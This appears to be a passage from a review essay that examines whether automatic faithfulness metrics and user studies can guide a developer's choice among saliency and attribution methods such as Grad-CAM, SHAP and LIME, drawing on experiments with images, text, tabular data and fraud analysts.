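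The losses on dog breeds are partly due to the mix of photographs. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of the wrong ones because the researchers had altered the image to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group did. Most of the aids made people accept more labels, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the original datasets, where most labels are right. With this weighting, people shown similar images judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence. All the other groups did worse than the rule.

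The prominent-object map did about as well as Grad-CAM, although it contained no information about the classifier. This suggests that people had little need for a faithful map in this task. Someone who can see that a bird is not a lorikeet can reject the label without knowing which pixels the classifier used.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on individual images with three automatic scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

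These correlations are probably too low, because as few as two people saw each image with each aid. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 80% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With two answers per image, a true correlation of 0.35 would then appear as about 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.35 would be a poor basis for choosing a method. More importantly, all three scores measure agreement with a human outline, so the study doesn't show whether removal tests would predict accuracy any better.

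### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared a removal test with people's performance. They recruited 1,150 participants for three image tasks and analysed about 720 after screening, or roughly 30 for each method in each task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on seven new images without explanations. A comparison group saw the same images and predictions but no explanations. Hase and Bansal's students took part in both conditions, but each participant in this study took part in only one, so improvement from practice could not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

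After K training images, the usefulness of a method is

Utility-K = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The overall utility score is the area under the curve of these values, which is roughly their average. With Grad-CAM, for example, accuracy in one task was 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1% after the three sessions, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9% without explanations. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and the utility is 1.34.

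In the first task, a network used the background to tell wolves from huskies, and the researchers chose images so that half its predictions were wrong. The second task used leaves from two plant families that don't differ in overall shape. The third used two species of fox that a standard classifier often confuses, again with half the predictions wrong. The control was a map of visually striking areas, made without using the classifier. The table shows the utility scores, with significant improvements in bold.

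| Method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one that helped significantly in two tasks. But Grad-CAM has a higher average over those tasks, 1.22 compared with 1.17. On leaves, SmoothGrad's 1.13 was significant and Grad-CAM's 1.10 was not, but the difference between them is tiny for groups of 30. A developer could reasonably prefer either method.

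No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows which regions of an image influence the classifier, but not which properties of those regions matter. For example, a map that highlights an animal's ears doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to their length, shape or colour. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that methods were less useful when those regions were more alike. The three tasks also differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

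Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, did not predict usefulness. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the wolf and leaf tasks. But each task compared only six methods, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The study therefore can't show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, and it could have missed a moderate benefit. Deletion also ranks methods differently depending on the replacement value, so the weak relationship may be due to the metric even if faithfulness itself matters.

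### Trust, skill and automatic scores

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency-map methods using people's opinions, people's task performance and automatic metrics. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information and communication technology, saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with saliency maps and estimated how often the classifier was right about that class. They also judged which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

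| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements of single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics, but people's accuracy estimates were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods. On single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better only than LIME. People's satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods.

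Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from its presentation. Participants saw its heatmap on top of a clear photograph, whereas LIME's maps showed the photograph faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. Kares and colleagues tried to compensate by placing the original photograph above every map. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped.

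They then tested whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps had better scores. For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, estimates were better for classes with lower (better) deletion scores. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were better for classes whose maps agreed more closely with the object's outline. But for Grad-CAM and LIME, estimates were also better for classes whose maps changed more when the image changed slightly, which robustness metrics count against a method.

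One of the surprising results probably comes from reading a metric backwards. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as the sign of a concise map, but Quantus, the software library they used, calculates sparseness as a Gini index, which is higher for concise maps. That would explain why their two complexity metrics rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. With the direction corrected, more concise maps went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as the researchers had expected.

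None of these associations is strong evidence, because everyone saw the same 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. For example, a classifier that is nearly always right about zebras may be easy to assess and produce tidy maps of them, even if the maps don't help people assess it.

In an earlier study, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) asked 62 people whether a face was happy or angry while showing only the pixels that a method had scored highest. People recognised the expression most often with Guided Backpropagation, then LRP, then the gradient. The classifier's performance on the same masked faces did not rank the methods consistently. But this task measures which pixels help a person recognise an expression. Guided Backpropagation tends to pick out edges, which may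 help people whether or not the classifier relies on them.

### Methods that differ too little, or in too many ways

The weak correlations could mean that users don't benefit from faithfulness, or that these studies couldn't detect the benefit because they compared methods of similar faithfulness whose maps looked very different. For example, Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy for people to use. The two attribution methods they kept had both done well in earlier benchmarks.

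A study of explanations that differed more in quality did find a link. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) highlighted 10 or 20 words in a text and asked crowd workers to guess a network's output. The words were chosen at random, by LIME with 500 or 5,000 samples, by the gradient, or by a version of Occlusion that deletes single words. The automatic test measured the share of words that had to be deleted to change the prediction. On film reviews, this was 68% for random choice, 20% for LIME with 500 samples, 7% for LIME with 5,000, and 6% for both the gradient and Occlusion. These scores correlated moderately with people's performance.

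That result shows that a removal test can predict people's performance, but the task made this easy. The highlighted words were the ones that favoured the network's answer, so they could reveal that answer. In one negative review that the network classified as positive, the highlights included "funniest" and "hilarious". Much of the correlation may also come from the randomly chosen words, and a developer doesn't need a metric to reject random highlighting.

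*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that represent absent features in different ways. It controlled for the differences in appearance by showing all eight in the same bar-chart format with the same style of text. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on subjects such as fraud and credit.

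No version significantly changed the accuracy of participants' decisions compared with having no explanation. The odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. For a version with a ratio near 1, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. Several versions made participants more confident, which is worrying when accuracy does not improve.

The metrics did not predict which versions people found clear. The version with the best deletion score had the lowest odds of a "clear" rating, and the one with the best insertion score also did badly. The version people found clearest had a middling deletion score and tied for the worst insertion score. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found similarly weak links between metrics and user perception for explanations that describe a changed input, even when it combined several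 metrics.

The SHAP study makes differences in appearance a less convincing explanation for the metrics' poor results. It is weaker evidence on whether faithfulness helps people decide, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the metrics only against clarity and confidence. Accuracy hardly varied between versions, so there was little difference for a metric to predict. Participants also saw the model's score for each case and could have relied on that instead of the bar chart.

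### Changing only the correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided both problems by making their own explanations. Their 200 participants looked at line charts of 200 points, each with a peak or a valley 30 points wide hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI assigned charts with the peak to class A and those with the valley to class B. Participants, who didn't know this rule, practised on 20 charts, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback.

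Every chart had a heatmap that showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. In the 100% group, the highlight covered the peak or valley exactly, apart from some noise that the researchers added for realism. In the other groups, they moved the highlight sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55% of the peak or valley. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Even a perfect heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because participants still had to notice the shape of the line under it.

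| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 |

Guessing would give an average accuracy of .500. Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps at 70% and 55% than with perfect heatmaps, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not fall significantly from 70% to 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more between those two levels.

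They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But a steady decline would look much the same. Accuracy fell by about 7 points from 100% to 85% and by 8 from 85% to 70%, which left it only 4 points above guessing, with little room to fall further. An easier task might have shown a continued decline from 70% to 55%.

The comparison between the 85% and 100% groups, which matters most to a developer choosing between two good methods, was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Results in the top group varied more than the researchers had planned for, so the study had too few participants to produce a narrower interval. Detecting a true loss of about 6.6 points with 80% probability would take roughly 125 people per group.

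Perfect heatmaps did not help everyone. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others scored near .500. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of high scorers, and nobody in the 70% or 55% groups scored above .75. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers in the 100% group could describe the rule. As with the foxes, showing people where to look did not tell them what to look for. Some participants in every group described only the highlighting and never mentioned the line beneath it.

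Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their average accuracy was close to guessing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) likewise argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied.

### What a simulated AI can settle

The experiment is good evidence that faithfulness sometimes matters to users. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and changed only the position of the highlighting, so the fall in accuracy must come from the incorrect heatmaps. Baer and colleagues also cite three experiments in which deliberately wrong explanations lowered people's performance, including one on identifying birds. Those experiments measured joint decisions with an AI, so performance may have fallen because people trusted the AI too much or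 too little rather than because they misunderstood it.

It is harder to tell whether real attribution methods differ enough to matter. A heatmap with 70% correctness in this study had shifted by only 9 of the chart's 200 points. Its intersection over union, which also counts highlighting outside the feature, would be 21/39, or about 0.54. No formula converts either number into a deletion score, so a developer can't tell where Grad-CAM or SHAP would fall on the study's correctness scale.

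Real methods also make different mistakes, such as scattering small scores over the whole input or missing one of two features that work together. People might cope better with those errors than with a neat highlight in the wrong place. Every participant in the study had a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the less correct ones misled people or just didn't help them. The simulated AI was also always right, so a heatmap that correctly explained the AI also showed what mattered for the task. In debugging, however, a faithful heatmap of a flawed model highlights something that a sensible person would ignore.

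Baer and colleagues didn't use a trained model, so they could set the correctness of explanations directly but couldn't test whether any automatic metric measures it. A metric can predict how well people do only if it tracks faithfulness and faithfulness helps people. Judging by the group averages and standard deviations, correctness accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy between participants, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.36. If a metric had a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and no other connection to people's accuracy, it would correlate with their accuracy at only about 0.18. A study with two answers per image could easily miss a relationship that weak, even if more faithful explanations do help people on average.

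## Does the best method change with the task?

A developer who doesn't trust the automatic metrics could test several attribution methods on one realistic task, then use the one that performs best for everything. This works only if the same method also performs best on other tasks. The most direct way to check is to compare the same methods on different tasks.

### LIME and SHAP on three questions

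*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* compares explanations for three uses, replacing the user with a trained network. The network receives what the user would see, such as a person's records and the SHAP scores for those records, and learns from examples to answer the user's question. Its accuracy on new cases measures how much useful information the explanation contains.

The first use is to predict an income model's output. The second is to judge whether raising one feature would raise a model's output. The third is to check the training data for an error, in which someone has filled in missing ages with the average age, 38, for some of the high earners. The table shows the accuracy of the trained network and of people. The GAM is a separate model whose own curves serve as its explanation.

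| Explanation | Predict the output: network | People | Effect of a change: network | People | Data error: network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 82% | 99.7% | 69% | 75.9% | 48% |
| SHAP | 99.3% | – | 64.9% | 41% | 100% | 67% |
| GAM | 98.8% | – | 63.5% | 46% | 100% | 64% |
| None | 88.7% | 71% | 60.3% | 49% | 67.3% | 41% |

The first use doesn't really distinguish LIME from SHAP. The trained network received an explanation of the output it had to predict, and SHAP scores add up to that output (minus a constant). The LIME explanation also included LIME's estimate of the output. With LIME's coefficients alone, the network's accuracy fell to 96.3%, below SHAP's. The human figures are a poor check on the network's results because they come from Hase and Bansal, whose forward test withheld explanations during prediction, and because they appear to pool the forward and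 counterfactual tests.

The other two uses do separate them. For the second, groups of 20 people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and said whether a longer piece would cost more. A model of the kind the researchers used shows why SHAP failed:

price = 30 + (height − 12)² − (length − 12)²

Suppose lengths in the data are spread evenly between 7 and 17. The average of (length − 12)² is then about 8.3, so a piece of length 11 gets a SHAP score of −1 + 8.3 = 7.3 for its length. A piece of length 13 gets the same score, even though more length raises the price at 11 and lowers it at 13. LIME fits a line to the model near the input, so its coefficient for length can be positive at 11 and negative at 13.

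For the data error, each person saw plots of 1,000 explanations, and SHAP beat LIME. This is probably because the filled-in ages create a sudden jump at 38, which is visible when SHAP scores are plotted against age, while LIME's lines tend to smooth it over. Showing many explanations was essential, as the trained network's accuracy with SHAP rose from 63.2% when given one explanation to 84% with ten and 99.8% with a hundred.

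The ranking of these two methods on tabular data reversed between tasks, and both differences were statistically significant among human participants. This is the clearest evidence that the best method depends on the task, but it comes from small groups and from a pricing model designed around a known weakness of Shapley values. Some of the groups without a useful explanation also scored well below 50%, so the gaps between groups overstate how much better than guessing the top groups did.

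Sarpong and Commey list the preferred methods for each domain. For tabular data they name LIME and two versions of SHAP, so advice by data type wouldn't have settled which method to use.

### Four kinds of fault

"Debugging" is also too broad to count as one task. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on image networks with four faults: a spurious background, wrong labels in the training data, accidentally reset weights, and inputs from outside the network's training domain.

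For the first fault, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use them. They measured the similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and an answer key that marks the whole background evenly. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two that did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, scored below 0.08.

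A second answer key reversed that result, and VarGrad came first with 0.98. This key weights the background by an attribution map of the same background without the animal. That sensibly allows for a network that uses only parts of the background, but it also means the score partly compares attribution maps with each other. The experiment gives weaker support for any ranking of the methods than for the general finding that they respond to a spurious background.

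For the second fault, they flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared each mislabelled image's map with the map of the same image from a network that had been given the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, and they concluded that the maps might not help find wrong labels. That is probably right in practice, but similar maps can still be faithful. If the network ignored the wrong label and still recognised a bird by its wings, its map should not change.

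Guided Backpropagation and related methods failed the weight-resetting test, as they had in the earlier randomisation checks. With unfamiliar inputs, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. They made gradient maps for pictures of clothing using two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was close to zero. A developer who only looked at the heatmap could easily miss that the network had not been trained on clothing.

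Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. When the classifier had been trained on wrong labels, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1 respectively, but people mostly cited the classifier's wrong predictions as their reason. The spurious background was the only case in which a majority objected that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture. The median ratings in that case were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the classifier. Since everyone saw a map, the study can't show how people would have done with predictions alone.

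### Faults that nobody suspects

In the bird experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the problem. A developer's search for unknown faults is more like choosing a method for an unknown use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

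They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes switched more than 85% of predictions to the affected class, and as clean if it switched fewer than 10%. The table shows how closely each method's maps of tagged images matched the tag's position, measured by SSIM.

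| Method | Hands: faulty network | Hands: clean network | Dogs: faulty network | Dogs: clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation matched the tag best both when the network was using the tag and when it was ignoring it, and a match in the second case would be a false alarm. On hands, Integrated Gradients had the largest gap between faulty and clean networks, so a developer who wanted to avoid false alarms might prefer it. On dogs, the gap almost vanished for every method, and for the gradient it was reversed. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

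*Feature salience* (2026) also found that the importance methods gave to a watermark in an image depended mainly on how visually prominent it was. Whether the training images had contained watermarks explained at most 33% of the variation in importance. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that watermarks had low pixel values instead of high ones, most methods gave them less importance.

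A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images. On untagged hands, the SSIM between maps from the faulty and clean networks was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not raise suspicion. That conclusion is hard to judge from these numbers, because by their own rule of thumb a value below 0.4 means that two maps look only weakly alike. The comparison also lacks a baseline, the similarity between maps from two clean networks, which could be low too.

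They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 out of 5 for people who saw only predictions and 3 for those who saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps apparently made people more doubtful, but a 3 is still far from a rejection. With a warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. Only TCAV, which tests a network for a concept that the user names in advance, lowered the median to 2, and only with a warning.

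### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how the 2022 study measured detection. They applied its measures to artificial heatmaps. Perfect maps scored 1.000 for finding a known fault, but pure noise scored 0.965, so a high SSIM is weak evidence that a map points to the fault.

Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell faulty networks from clean ones by their explanations. They used simple pictures of shapes and three spurious signals: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each signal they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks, trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on the rest. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the explanations contained no usable information.

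| Spurious signal | Heatmaps, all images | Heatmaps, affected class without the signal | Influential training examples, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The middle column is surprising because heatmaps revealed the fault even in pictures that didn't contain the spurious signal. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see the differences the classifier relied on, which would explain why the human testers did badly.

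This shows that the maps contain information about the fault, but not that a developer could use it. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same fault that it later had to detect. A developer who had such networks would already know the fault. A more relevant test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and check whether it detects the noise.

### Fraud analysts, tested twice

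Two studies of online fraud come much closer to real work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional analysts who review purchases that a retailer's fraud model is unsure about. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. All were shown as a list of the six most important features.

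Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and purchases that were new to them. They made several changes:

- They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected purchases so that half were fraudulent.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
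- Two extra conditions showed explanations made of randomly chosen features or of obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.
- The main measure was money instead of accuracy.

The money measure is the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. With the values the researchers chose, blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80, because the customer may give up on the purchase or the shop. Letting through a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. The researchers divide the total cost of wrong decisions by the value of all legitimate orders, including future purchases.

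| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
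| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, the score seemed to reduce accuracy, and the explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. In the 2022 study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the score helped, but the explanations added time without further benefit, and random features did as well as real explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

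The fraud rate matters because accuracy is a weighted average of two rates:

accuracy = (fraud rate) × (share of frauds caught) + (1 − fraud rate) × (share of legitimate orders approved)

Analysts in the 2021 study caught 31.1% of frauds and approved 88.0% of legitimate orders with SHAP, compared with 27.0% and 89.9% with LIME. When half the orders are fraudulent, overall accuracy is about 59.5% with SHAP and 58.5% with LIME. At the real fraud rate of 15%, the same decisions would be about 79.5% accurate with SHAP and 80.5% with LIME. These differences are too small to mean much, but they show that the mix of cases alone can change which method is more accurate. At the 15% rate, approving every order would be about 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

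The fraud rate doesn't explain everything, because with the same reweighting, the 2021 accuracy would still be lower with the score (72%) than without it (77%). Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix didn't match what the analysts expected. The difference could also be due to chance, since each of those conditions had only about 100 legitimate orders.

Ranking the methods by revenue instead of accuracy changed the order again. In 2022, LIME had the highest accuracy but the largest loss of revenue, though the differences in revenue were not significant. Missing a fraud is the expensive mistake, and analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone but only 38 to 41% with the real explanations. With roughly 75 frauds in each condition, a real drop of that size or a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

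Even the ranking by speed changed. LIME was the slowest of the three methods in 2021 and the fastest in 2022. The 2022 times include ten minutes for every purchase passed to a senior analyst, and the researchers ran the explanation conditions one after another, beginning with SHAP. The researchers suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations over time. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense. The analysts nevertheless felt more certain with explanations, and said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone.

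For a developer, the 2022 study is the better guide to fraud review, because its conditions are closer to the job and the random explanations provide a fair comparison. But it included only three analysts and one retailer, so it can't show whether explanations would help less experienced reviewers, or whether any of the methods is better than the others.

### Which features matter, and in which direction

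The best method can change even when the model, data and intervention stay the same. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to judge from these features whether a film review is positive, and used attribution methods to explain the probe.

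To check the scores, they increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how far the model's next-word prediction shifted from "awful" towards "wonderful". The table shows the rank correlation of each method's scores with the size of that shift (importance) and with the signed shift (direction). Bold correlations were statistically significant.

| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
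|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

With the linear probe, someone who wanted a list of influential features should prefer SHAP, while someone who wanted to make the model more positive should use the probe's plain weights. The three attribution methods share a row because they are algebraically identical there. For feature j with weight wⱼ, each gives

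score = wⱼ × (average of feature j in the test sentences − average in the reference sentences)

This formula probably explains why the scores lost the direction. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages is largely chance. It can be negative even for a feature that pushes the model towards "wonderful", while the weight keeps its sign. If so, the fault is in averaging signed scores over many sentences, and SHAP should do better on single sentences, which it did. Among active features, the average correlation with direction rose from −0.31 with averaged scores to 0.14 with single-sentence scores for the linear probe, and from −0.44 to 0.09 for the neural network. The single-sentence scores were still only weakly related to direction.

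Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. They measured how often a feature changed by the edit scored higher than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 when they added a phrase expressing an opinion, but 0.52 when they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence. A method that does well at finding what is present in an input may therefore be of little help to a user who wants to know what is missing.

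These correlations are modest, and they come from one small model and one kind of text. The results also varied with the choice of features. When the researchers repeated the test on random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### Running the model instead

A simple alternative to attribution is to run the model on many test inputs and look for patterns in its answers. An attribution map describes only one input, so anyone who wants to know how the model behaves on other inputs has to run it on them anyway, and may then find whatever the map would have shown. If this argument is right, the choice between attribution methods hardly matters, because none of them adds much.

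Several results support it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* trained a network to recognise wrong labels in photographs of dogs. The network was more than 95% accurate when given the classifier's predictions, but only 50 to 65% accurate when given saliency maps. The quality testers in the 2020 study also relied mainly on predictions, and the fraud analysts did no better with explanations than with the score alone. Similar training images helped Nguyen and colleagues' participants more than Grad-CAM's heatmaps did on ordinary photographs, though not on dog breeds.

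The tests with furniture and missing ages seem to contradict this, because participants did much better with the right explanation than with the model's outputs. But the participants couldn't run the model themselves. Running it once more with a longer table would have answered the furniture question, and counting the ages in the training data might have shown that too many people were aged 38.

Examining outputs works badly when a spurious feature always appears with the right answer. If every X-ray with a hospital tag shows a young child's hand, a network that reads the tag will be correct on all of them. A map that highlights the tag could still prompt the developer to test whether the network relies on it, although the map could be a false alarm, like those in the 2022 study.

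## Can a method be chosen before the task is known?

A developer who uses an attribution map to look for an unsuspected fault has to choose a method before knowing what the fault is. Most people in this position use more than one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

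Nearly all the interviewees said that scores from different methods can't be compared directly, so they looked at the five or ten highest-ranked features instead. They considered two methods to disagree if they picked different features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

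### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. If each method lists its k highest-scoring features, then

feature agreement = (number of features on both lists) / k

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only features in the same position on both lists. If one method lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and age, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

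Feature agreement was fairly high on records of criminal defendants, but each list contained five of the seven features, so two random lists would share 71% of their features on average. On sentences from news articles, with lists of 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random lists would score about 0.02.

Some of this disagreement follows from what the methods compute. On tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs did not agree with each other. We would expect this if the gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect of changing a feature, which is what the loan applicant wants to know, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients measure how much the feature's present value contributes, which is what the auditor wants to know. Someone who knew which question they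 were asking could rule out two of the four methods.

The same method can also give different results under different settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes earlier work in which Occlusion's heatmap shifted when the researchers changed the size of the grey square. Choosing a method before the task is known therefore also means choosing its settings.

### How people settle a disagreement

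Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to 25 researchers and industry practitioners, and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. The question didn't specify a purpose, so it is a fair test of how people choose when the task is unknown. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it, and Gradient × Input in only 7% of those involving Gradient × Input.

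About a third of the reasons people gave for choosing a method concerned its theory or how recent it was, and another third were that its explanation matched their intuition. Many of the rest were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, 12 of these 14 people.

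The eight experienced users whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed had relied on popularity to choose a method, and the habit seems to have lasted. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who could give several reasons for their choice of method. Ease of implementation or good documentation was the most common reason (53%), followed by popularity (47%), and only 29% cited rigorous research. About a quarter said they hadn't known which method to choose. These samples are small, but they all suggest that people often choose methods by popularity. Popularity is some evidence in a method's favor, since researchers have tested popular methods more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that a method suits a particular use.

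### Ruling methods out

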